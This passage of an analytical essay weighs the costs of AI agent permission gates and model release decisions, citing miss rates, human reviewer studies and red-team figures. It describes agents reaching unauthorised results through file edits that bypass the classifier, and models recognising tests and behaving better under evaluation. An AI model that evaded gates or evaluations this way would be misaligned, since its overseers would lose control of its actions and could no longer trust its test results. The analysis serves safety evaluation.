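| Auto mode, both stages | – | 5.7% | The same 1,000 |
| Auto-review | 0.9% | 9.7% | Synthetic overeager actions |
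| Auto-review | – | 0.7% | Synthetic prompt injections |

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and OpenAI measured them on requests that its staff had approved. The rates don't show which gate is better, because OpenAI's Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox and the companies tested their gates on different dangerous cases.

The miss rate depends partly on which actions are judged severe enough to count. OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack, and it rises to 9.8% if destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review mostly allowed those additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

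### The cost ratios behind auto mode

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach Anthropic's classifier is dangerous. A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs R. For every 1,000 actions, the expected results are

| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1 | 0 | R |
| Both stages | 0.17 | 4.0 | 0.17R + 4.0 |
| Fast stage alone | 0.066 | 84.9 | 0.066R + 84.9 |
| Block everything | 0 | 999 | 999 |

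Using both stages has a lower expected cost than having no gate when 0.83R exceeds 4.0, or R is above about 5. Dropping the second stage prevents another 0.104 misses but adds 80.9 false alarms, so it lowers the expected cost further when R is above about 780. Blocking everything prevents the last 0.066 misses but adds 914 more false alarms, so it has the lowest expected cost only when R is above about 13,850. The slope of the ROC curve between each pair of settings gives the same thresholds for R.

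If dangerous actions are ten times rarer, each of these ratios is about ten times higher.

| Share of dangerous actions | No gate is best | Both stages are best | Fast stage alone is best | Blocking everything is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | R below 5 | 5 to 780 | 780 to 13,850 | Above 13,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | R below 48 | 48 to 7,800 | 7,800 to 138,600 | Above 138,600 |

Anthropic says that a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once. If a retry takes 30 seconds and 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, using both stages is right when a typical miss takes up between two and a half minutes and six and a half hours of someone's time. At 1 in 10,000, the range is from 24 minutes to 65 hours. Restoring a deleted branch fits easily in either range. A leaked password or a deleted customer database could do far more harm, and for these the stricter fast stage would be better.

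A gate can use different thresholds for different kinds of action. By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To take such an action, the user has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. This amounts to setting a much higher cost ratio for leaks than for other mistakes.

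False alarms also become more harmful as they accumulate, which favours the second stage. A gate that wrongly blocks 8.5% of safe actions would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and Claude Code would go back to asking the user. At 0.4%, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 actions. The figure for blocking everything is even less realistic, since an agent that can't run any commands loses far more than one retry per command.

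The same calculation is much less informative about OpenAI's choice. If 1 in 1,000 requests to leave the sandbox is dangerous, Auto-review is better than no gate when R is above about 10, and blocking every request is better than Auto-review only when R is above about 10,200. OpenAI published only one setting, so we can't narrow this range by comparing it with a stricter or looser one.

### How far to trust these ratios

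The finding that auto mode is better than no gate at an R of about 5 is robust to uncertainty in the miss rate. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. At either end of that interval, the minimum R stays between 4 and 6.

The ratio of 780 is much less certain because it depends on the difference between the two miss rates, which is only about five actions out of 52. If the difference were three actions, the ratio would be about 1,400, and if it were eight, about 530. The 6.6% miss rate doesn't match a whole number of actions, since three of 52 is 5.8% and four is 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. On the synthetic attempts to leak data, where the miss rates are 1.8% and 5.7%, the ratio is about 2,070.

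Anthropic also adjusted the fast stage to catch more of the same 52 actions, so its miss rate on new actions is probably higher. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

The false-alarm rates come from different data, the 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic's employees, who may use Claude Code differently from its customers. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 include file reads and project edits, which skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the false-alarm rates for actions that reach the classifier would double, and so would the ratios of 5 and 780.

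Counting blocks doesn't fill these gaps. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and takes this as evidence that the gate is useful. But with a 0.4% false-alarm rate, 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if no action were dangerous. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of blocks would stop a dangerous action.

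### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic wrote in March that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. It called auto mode a clear improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. In August it published a study of how carefully people approve actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

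| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers, who caught 13.6% of the commands, would also have been a poor backup for the classifier, which caught 89.0%. They refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands it allowed, so having a person check everything the classifier approved would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

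The testers had little reason to be careful, because no mistake could hurt them or their work. A developer with a production database open might read the prompts more closely. The dangerous commands were also swapped in, so they may have had nothing to do with the tester's task, which would make them easier to catch for a classifier that compares each command with the user's request. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

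The biggest omission is how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study, which matters because a gate that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March can't be used instead, because Anthropic had changed the classifier since then.

Other studies found that people catch far more unsafe requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, and half of the requests were unsafe. Participants who saw an ordinary prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the safe ones. Another group also saw the user's original instructions and a statement of the combined result of the agent's steps, such as sending an auditor a file that contained forbidden data. This group refused 76% of the unsafe requests and 14%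 of the safe ones, but their median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

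So 13.6% isn't a fixed limit on human attention. But unsafe requests made up half of what people saw in one of these studies and more than a third in the other, which probably made participants more alert. The testers in Anthropic's study saw one dangerous command in a session, which is closer to real work.

### When asking a person is worth the cost

The three-action rule from the clinical method assumed that the reviewer never errs. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches a share c of harmful actions and wrongly refuses a share f of acceptable ones. Asking about an action with probability p of being harmful then has an expected cost of

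H + p(1 − c)M + (1 − p)fB

where, as in the earlier example, a review (H) costs 1, approving a harmful action (M) costs 1,000 and blocking an acceptable one (B) costs 10. For a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions and never refuses a safe one, the cost of asking is 1 + 864p. This is less than the cost of approving, 1,000p, when p is above 1/136, or 0.74%. It is less than the cost of blocking, 10(1 − p), when p is below 9/874, or 1.03%.

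| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught | Safe actions refused | Range in which asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 0.1% to 90% |
| Hossain and colleagues, detailed prompt | 76% | 14% | 0.32% to 3.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 6% | 0.27% to 2.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 8% | 0.41% to 1.5% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | Assumed 0% | 0.74% to 1.03% |

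With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, asking saves very little even in the narrow range where it is the best option. At a probability of 0.99%, approving and blocking each have an expected cost of 9.90, while asking has an expected cost of 9.55. A review by these testers would never be worthwhile if it cost more than 1.35. For a perfect reviewer, that limit would be 9.9.

The top of the range falls furthest because a careless reviewer adds risk where the gate would otherwise block. Blocking an action with a 5% chance of harm has an expected cost of 9.5. Sending it to a perfect reviewer costs 1, but sending it to one of these testers costs 44, so the gate should block it rather than rely on a tester who will probably approve it whether or not it is harmful.

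Better prompts widen the range in which asking is best, even if they take longer to read. If the detailed prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study doubles the cost of a review, asking is still best between 0.45% and 2.6%. All these ranges are calculated with the same catch rate at every score, although people may do better on actions that look more suspicious.

Cost models for permission gates can go wrong by leaving out the reviewer's mistakes. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) assigns a cost to each step the agent takes alone, a higher cost to each step sent to a person, and a penalty to each error the agent makes alone. Its estimate of how often a job finishes safely assumes that every step sent to a person is done correctly. Suppose a job has eight easy steps, which the agent gets right 99% of the time, and two hard steps, which it gets right 80% of the time and sends to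 a person. The formula gives a 92% chance that the whole job is right. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of the agent's mistakes on the hard steps, the chance is 63%.

Yan's study has a similar example with real people. In one condition, a language model screened the assistant's 18 actions and sent ten of them to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. The participants then approved those seven 46% of the time, so the whole system stopped only 54% of them.

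### How too many prompts weaken a gate

A gate that asks about almost every command sets its lower threshold near zero. With the costs above and 1 dangerous action in 1,000, asking one of Anthropic's testers about everything would have an expected cost of 1.86 per action. That is worse than having no gate and approving everything without looking, which would cost 1. Auto mode with both stages would cost about 0.21.

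Asking often may also make the reviewer worse at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% catch rate, asking isn't worth a cost of 1, however likely the command is to be dangerous. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster or more careless from the start.

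Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. High approval rates alone don't show that users review carelessly, because if 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is more informative, because it shows that users do push back when a decision seems worth their time.

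Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are the clearest sign that a threshold is badly placed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node script, which in practice lets an agent do almost anything. Also, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

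Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's users did the same. A sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such habits to actual damage. It collected 290 reports of AI agents harming people's files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only accidents, they can't show how often automatic approval goes well.

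A stricter gate can let more harm through if its false alarms lead users to switch it off. The fast stage of auto mode catches 93.4% of dangerous actions on its own, and the two stages together catch 83%. If the fast stage's extra false alarms led users to switch the gate off for just over 11% of their actions, it would catch no more than the two stages together. A developer who sets a threshold from expected costs should include this effect in the cost of a false alarm. Auto mode limits the damage by ignoring the broadest exemptions, so a rule that allows every Python script has no effect while auto mode is on.

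Fewer prompts don't guarantee closer attention, however. Some of Yan's participants wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. The sessions may have been too short for anyone to tire of the prompts, and writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

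Data from real sessions also favour auto mode, but are less conclusive. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also doesn't say how often its systems flagged sessions of each kind.

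### An independent test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left unclear what the agent was authorised to do. They wrote 128 prompts about four routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling a job on a server. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but might not specify which branches or whose job. They then judged whether each of the 253 actions that changed something was authorised. Auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval: 74% to 87%).

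Many of these actions never reached the classifier. When the agent lacked the usual command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file in the project, which auto mode allows without a check. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts, and combining them with the percentages in the paper yields this breakdown:

| | Unauthorised and blocked | Unauthorised and allowed | Authorised and blocked | Authorised and allowed |
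|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Classifier never saw the action | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Of the 115 misses, 51 (44%) were actions that were never sent to the classifier, so a classifier that blocked everything it received would still have missed 36% of the unauthorised actions. OpenAI's Auto-review has the same kind of gap. Its documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that it evaluates only requests to cross a boundary, so it does not review actions that do damage inside the sandbox.

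The classifier also did badly on the actions it did check, blocking 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones, which is no better than chance. For any value of R, either blocking everything or blocking nothing would have a lower expected cost than using this gate. A different threshold would change how many actions the gate blocks, but it probably wouldn't make the gate better at telling unauthorised actions from authorised ones.

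The 81% miss rate is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out. Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work and were dangerous enough for someone to object. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and left the boundary vague, and more than half of the resulting actions were unauthorised. A user who gives precise instructions should see a miss rate closer to 17%, and one who tells an agent to "clean things up" on a shared server could see one much closer to 81%. Both figures are for the early version of auto mode.

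According to Machine Heart, the classifier's false-alarm rate rose with the stakes, from 9% when the prompts described low-risk development systems to 35% when they described important shared ones. A higher cost ratio should have this effect. But the classifier missed 94% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 78% when it covered the widest group. It seems to have responded more to how sweeping a command looked than to whether the user had authorised it.

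### What a gate cannot see

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't contain enough information for any threshold to work. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for deleting temporary files. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of the paper's two example projects it deletes the source code.

Researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command. They ran Claude Code's auto mode with other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, so the results test Anthropic's design rather than its current product. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins.

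Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, and left the agent and the approving model unchanged. Caper runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the approving model a list of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace. Harm fell to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks, and false blocks occurred on 2.0% of the twins.

They conclude that gates which read only text fail because they lack information about an action's effects, not because they are too lenient. Strictness did help in one test outside Claude Code, where a cautious approver that read the whole conversation but no list of effects kept harm down to 17.6%, but it also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. With the list, harm was 7.8% and false blocks were 1.0%. The extra evidence reduced both kinds of error, which a different threshold could not have done.

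Gathering the evidence in this experiment took only about half a second for each command that Caper allowed. But Caper can't take back an email or a payment, so it has to block network access during the trial run, and a malicious tool might do no harm until it is outside the sandbox. On a second benchmark with a wider range of harms, Caper reduced the share of harmful outcomes inside Claude Code only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

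### What outsiders need to judge a threshold

Checking a gate's threshold requires false-alarm and miss rates for the same version at several levels of strictness. Anthropic's two settings were enough to bound R, while OpenAI's single setting left a range from 10 to 10,200. Miss rates alone can be misleading. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't report the change in false alarms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a stricter one.

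Developers should also report how often dangerous actions reach the gate, since the implied ratios depend on it. Measuring this takes a lot of labelling. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten dangerous ones, and auto mode would let one or two of them through. A company would need to label hundreds of thousands of randomly sampled actions to estimate the miss rate well. It could reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the actions that the fast stage flagged and the second stage then allowed, if it corrected the rates for this oversampling.

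Outsiders could do some of the measuring if they had access. OpenAI has released the code for Auto-review. Anthropic hasn't released the code for auto mode, so *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, had to test it inside Claude Code. The paper could score only actions that the agent proposed there, so it had fewer cases for auto mode than for the other defences.

Independent tests also help separate the gate's effect from the agent's own resistance to attack. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Anthropic's models with auto mode on, but even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review reduced the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. Willison (2026), a software developer who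 writes about the security of coding agents, responded to Anthropic's results by asking for more independent confirmation.

The costs themselves are the hardest part to publish, but OpenAI has already written down a formula for a related product. Its AI code reviewer should report a possible bug when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is positive. If a real bug costs 20 to miss, checking a report costs 2 and a false alarm does another 1 in damage, the reviewer should speak up when it is more than 3/21, or 14%, sure. OpenAI calls the balance it chose an "opinionated guess" and lets users change it. A gate's developer could publish the same kind of formula with its own guesses filled in, and say whose losses it counted.

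Anthropic already grades harm from 0 to 10, with an overwritten scratch file at 0 and deleted production data at 7. If it published the classifier's misses by grade, users could assign their own cost to each grade instead of using one cost for every miss.

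## Release decisions and rare catastrophic harms

A permission gate checks thousands of actions a day, so its owner can count mistakes and adjust the threshold. A company releases a major model only a few times a year, and there are no past cases to count for the most concerning harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. In a release decision, a miss means releasing an unsafe model and a false alarm means holding back an acceptable one. The cost-based threshold still applies, but showing that a model meets it takes far more evidence.

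### A release rule based on odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies expected costs to red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model before launch. The rule uses odds, meaning the probability that the model is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable. If an unnecessary delay costs 1 and releasing an unsafe model costs R, the clinical threshold of 1/(1 + R) corresponds to odds of 1/R, so the developer should release when

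P(unsafe)/P(acceptable) ≤ 1/R

With R = 100, the odds must be 1 to 100 or lower, which is a probability of at most 0.99%.

A test result changes the odds by a factor known as the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that result from an unsafe model divided by the probability of getting it from an acceptable one. The odds after the test are the prior odds times this ratio, so the developer can release if

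likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(R × prior odds)

If the odds start even and R is 100, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower, which means the result must be at least 100 times as likely to come from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. An unsafe model gives a harmful reply to a share p of the test prompts, and an acceptable model to half that share. For n independent prompts with no harmful replies,

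likelihood ratio = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

When p is 1%, each clean reply multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995, and the ratio reaches 0.01 after 915 prompts. It takes 9,204 prompts when p is 0.1% and 92,097 when p is 0.01%. The eight public test sets that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts.

### What the sample sizes assume

When p is 1%, an acceptable model in this comparison still gives a harmful reply to 0.5% of prompts. Its chance of answering 915 prompts without a harmful reply is 0.995^915, or about 1%. An unsafe model's chance is about 0.01%, so a clean result is strong evidence that a model is acceptable. However, a developer who required a clean result would hold back about 99% of acceptable models.

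Counting harmful replies works better than requiring that there be none. A harmful reply is twice as likely to come from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one, so each one doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and about 138 clean replies cancel that increase. A developer could keep testing until the odds fall to 1 to 100. An acceptable model would need about 3,000 prompts on average to reach those odds, and an unsafe model would reach them at most 1% of the time.

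Setting the acceptable rate at p/2 also fits badly with an R of 100. Suppose a delay forfeits benefits worth 1 and an unsafe model does 101 in damage, for a net loss of 100. If damage is proportional to the number of harmful replies, the "acceptable" model does about 50 in damage, so it isn't worth releasing either. An R of 100 makes more sense if an acceptable model almost never fails. Then 459 clean prompts are enough when p is 1%, and 46,050 when it is 0.01%, both about half of Kaur's figures.

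Kaur keeps R at 100 for both harm rates. But a model that fails a hundred times less often does as much damage only if each failure is a hundred times worse. It could be worth testing 92,097 prompts or more to rule out rare failures in which a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, but not to rule out a rare rude reply.

### False certification and the rule of three

False certification happens when a model with an unacceptable harm rate passes a test by giving no harmful replies. For a harm rate p and n prompts, the probability is (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% harm rate would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, only 0.5% of the time, but one with a 0.1% harm rate would pass 59% of the time. Keeping the risk of false certification below 5% takes 299 prompts at a 1% harm rate and about 3,000 at 0.1%.

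A test with no harmful replies also puts an upper limit on the harm rate. If the harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful replies to n prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.57%. A rate of 0.57% would still mean 57,000 harmful replies to ten million similar requests.

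These calculations treat every prompt as a separate test, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between replies within a group. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then worth about 153 independent ones, and the requirement of 915 rises to about 3,100. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

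Repeated sampling causes a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave at least one response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the count doesn't show what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the more relevant rate for users.

If an LLM judge grades the replies and misses half of the harmful ones, the observed rate of harmful replies is half the true rate, so the developer needs about twice as many prompts. If the judge also flags 0.1% of harmless replies, a set of 92,097 prompts will produce about 92 false alarms for people to check.

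Adding test prompts of the same kind doesn't help if real users ask for different things. Kaur compared AdvBench and a second test set with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, and attackers' requests might look more like the test prompts. Without some link between the test and real use, a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate after release.

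A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. If an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. Three independent failures then lower the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 729. If the campaign would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, each failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and the same R of 100 requires 12 failures. The developer therefore needs to measure both success rates, which requires one reference model known to be unsafe and another known to be acceptable. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply, they count as one campaign.

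### How Anthropic words its threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets capability thresholds for models. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The main text doesn't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe or a cost ratio.

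One numerical threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A company reaches it if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This number describes a capability and doesn't specify how much risk the company will accept.

The policy comes closest to an expected-cost rule in its "risk-benefit determination", where Anthropic has to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision, and they could do so without writing down the cost of a catastrophe or a delay.

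The release rules in earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave no number for this either. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an "acceptable level" and promised a pause if safeguards weren't ready. The May 2025 version allowed release if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached one of these thresholds had come to require more subjective judgments than it would like.

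GovAI notes that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Proposals for new rules can have the same gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's policy proposal for defining its thresholds in much less detail than its legal structure.

Anthropic's published conclusions are also mostly verbal. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls severe, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely". A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, lays out the argument as a sum of risks, each the product of three terms, and most of the terms are rated only in words. Suppose all three terms of one product are "low". If "low" means 5%, the product is 0.0125%. If it means 20%, the product is 0.8%,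 64 times higher. With an R of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so only the 5% reading supports release.

Verbal ratings also make changes hard to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of high-stakes misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". If "very low" meant 0.01% and "low" meant 0.1%, the change would reverse a release decision at an R of 5,000 but not at an R of 100.

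A defender of the policy could reply that any number would be made up. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and a "strong argument" can include evidence that nobody knows how to turn into a probability. Outside reviewers can still examine such an argument.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of "very low" catastrophic risk from automated research (METR, 2026). In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

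### The guessed starting probability

Kaur's rule requires an estimate, made before testing starts, of the probability that the model is unsafe, and for a new kind of catastrophe that estimate is largely a guess. The table shows how many clean prompts the rule requires for different guesses.

| Probability of being unsafe before testing | R | Prompts if p is 1% | Prompts if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
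| 50% | 100 | 915 | 92,097 |
| 10% | 100 | 478 | 48,156 |
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 201 |
| 50% | 10,000 | 1,829 | 184,193 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 917 | 92,298 |

At an R of 100, a developer who starts from a probability of 1% needs two prompts, compared with 915 when starting from 50%. A developer who starts from 0.5% needs no test at all, because the odds are already below 1 to 100. A company that wants to release its model therefore has a reason to choose a low starting probability, and no amount of data on the new model can show that this choice was wrong.

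R is also a guess, but it often matters less in this calculation. Raising it from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of prompts if the starting odds are even, though the effect is much larger if the starting probability is 1%.

Developers can limit the problem by publishing the starting probabilities at which they would change their decision. If a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 and R is 10,000, release is right only for someone who started at odds of 1 to 100 or lower. A reviewer who thinks the starting probability was 10% can say so, which makes the source of the disagreement clear.

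In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to treating AI risk as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. The risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. That is a good reason to recalculate the odds after each new safeguard, though doing so still requires an estimate of how much the safeguard helps. It is also a good reason to compare releasing now with releasing after further work and with not releasing at all.

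### Harm that nobody can undo

Unlike a gate's many small errors, catastrophes don't average out over a series of releases, because one of them may end the series. Ten releases, each with an independent 0.99% chance of catastrophe, together carry a 9.5% chance of at least one. A company that checks each release separately can stay within its threshold every time and still expose everyone to a total risk it would not have accepted in a single decision.

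The simple rule also leaves out the value of waiting. A company that delays a model can still release it later, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. Expected-cost methods can include this value by adding a third option, to wait and decide again, which is worth more when the harm is permanent.

Consent is harder to fit into an expected-cost calculation. An engineered pandemic would kill many people who never used the model and would not share in the profits. Counting their losses in full, as the earlier example of leaked emails did, corrects the company's private cost ratio. But it doesn't answer the objection that a company has no right to impose a serious risk of death on strangers who never agreed to it, however large the total benefit.

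### When a model recognises the test

Kaur warns that a model may behave better when it detects a test. Suppose an acceptable model almost never fails, and an unsafe one has a 20% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. An unsafe model then has at least a 20% chance of passing, however many prompts the test has. The likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.2, so if the odds that the model is unsafe start even, a pass can lower them to 1 to 5 at best, and release is right only if R is 5 or lower. To justify release at an R of 100, the chance that an unsafe model deceives the test this way would have to be 1% or less.

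One limitation listed in Anthropic's August report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Adding more prompts of the same kind can't fix this. The developer needs evidence the model can't easily fake, perhaps from its internal activations or from tests that look like ordinary work.

### Ceilings and precaution

A regulator could set a fixed ceiling instead of using cost ratios, such as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model. As with an error-rate budget, a company couldn't loosen the ceiling after seeing the results. This also partly answers the consent objection, because no amount of profit would raise the ceiling. The regulator could also cap the total risk over a year, so that many small risks don't add up unnoticed.

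But a 0.1% ceiling gives the same decisions as an R of 999, whatever the model's benefits. It would block the release of a model that could cure a major disease if the risk were 0.11%, and allow one that writes advertisements if the risk were 0.09%. A company would also still have to estimate the probability of harm, so guesses and undetected deception are as much of a problem as they are with a threshold based on R.

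A precautionary default forbids release, or further development, until the developer shows that it is safe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver has to stop, because slowing down isn't enough when the edge can't be seen. This argument relies on the judgment that the danger is serious and that nobody knows how close it is, so it doesn't need a precise probability.

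An expected-cost rule can also favour stopping. If the chance of extinction is several percent and further work could lower it, stopping is the better choice for almost any plausible R. But a precautionary rule must specify what evidence would allow release to go ahead. Nobody could ever meet a requirement to prove zero risk. Any rule that accepts some risk contains a threshold, and the people who chose that threshold have weighed harm against delay without publishing the weights.

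Amodei opposes a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic gives a related reason in its policy for not promising to pause alone: developers with weaker safeguards would then set the pace. Such risks add to the cost of a delay, which lowers R. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000 and a delay costs 1 in lost benefits. If the delay also raises the chance of a rival causing the same catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it costs another 1, and R falls from about 1,000 to about 500.

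Any company in a race can make this argument, and outsiders will struggle to check the 0.1-point figure. Anthropic's policy therefore requires approval from its board and from a separate trust when comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead. A joint agreement would weaken the argument itself. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) called on AI companies to negotiate a common framework for pacing development, with outside parties able to verify that they keep to it.

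### What waiting costs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who die waiting for a cure didn't consent to the delay. Amodei still argues for slowing down, because an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

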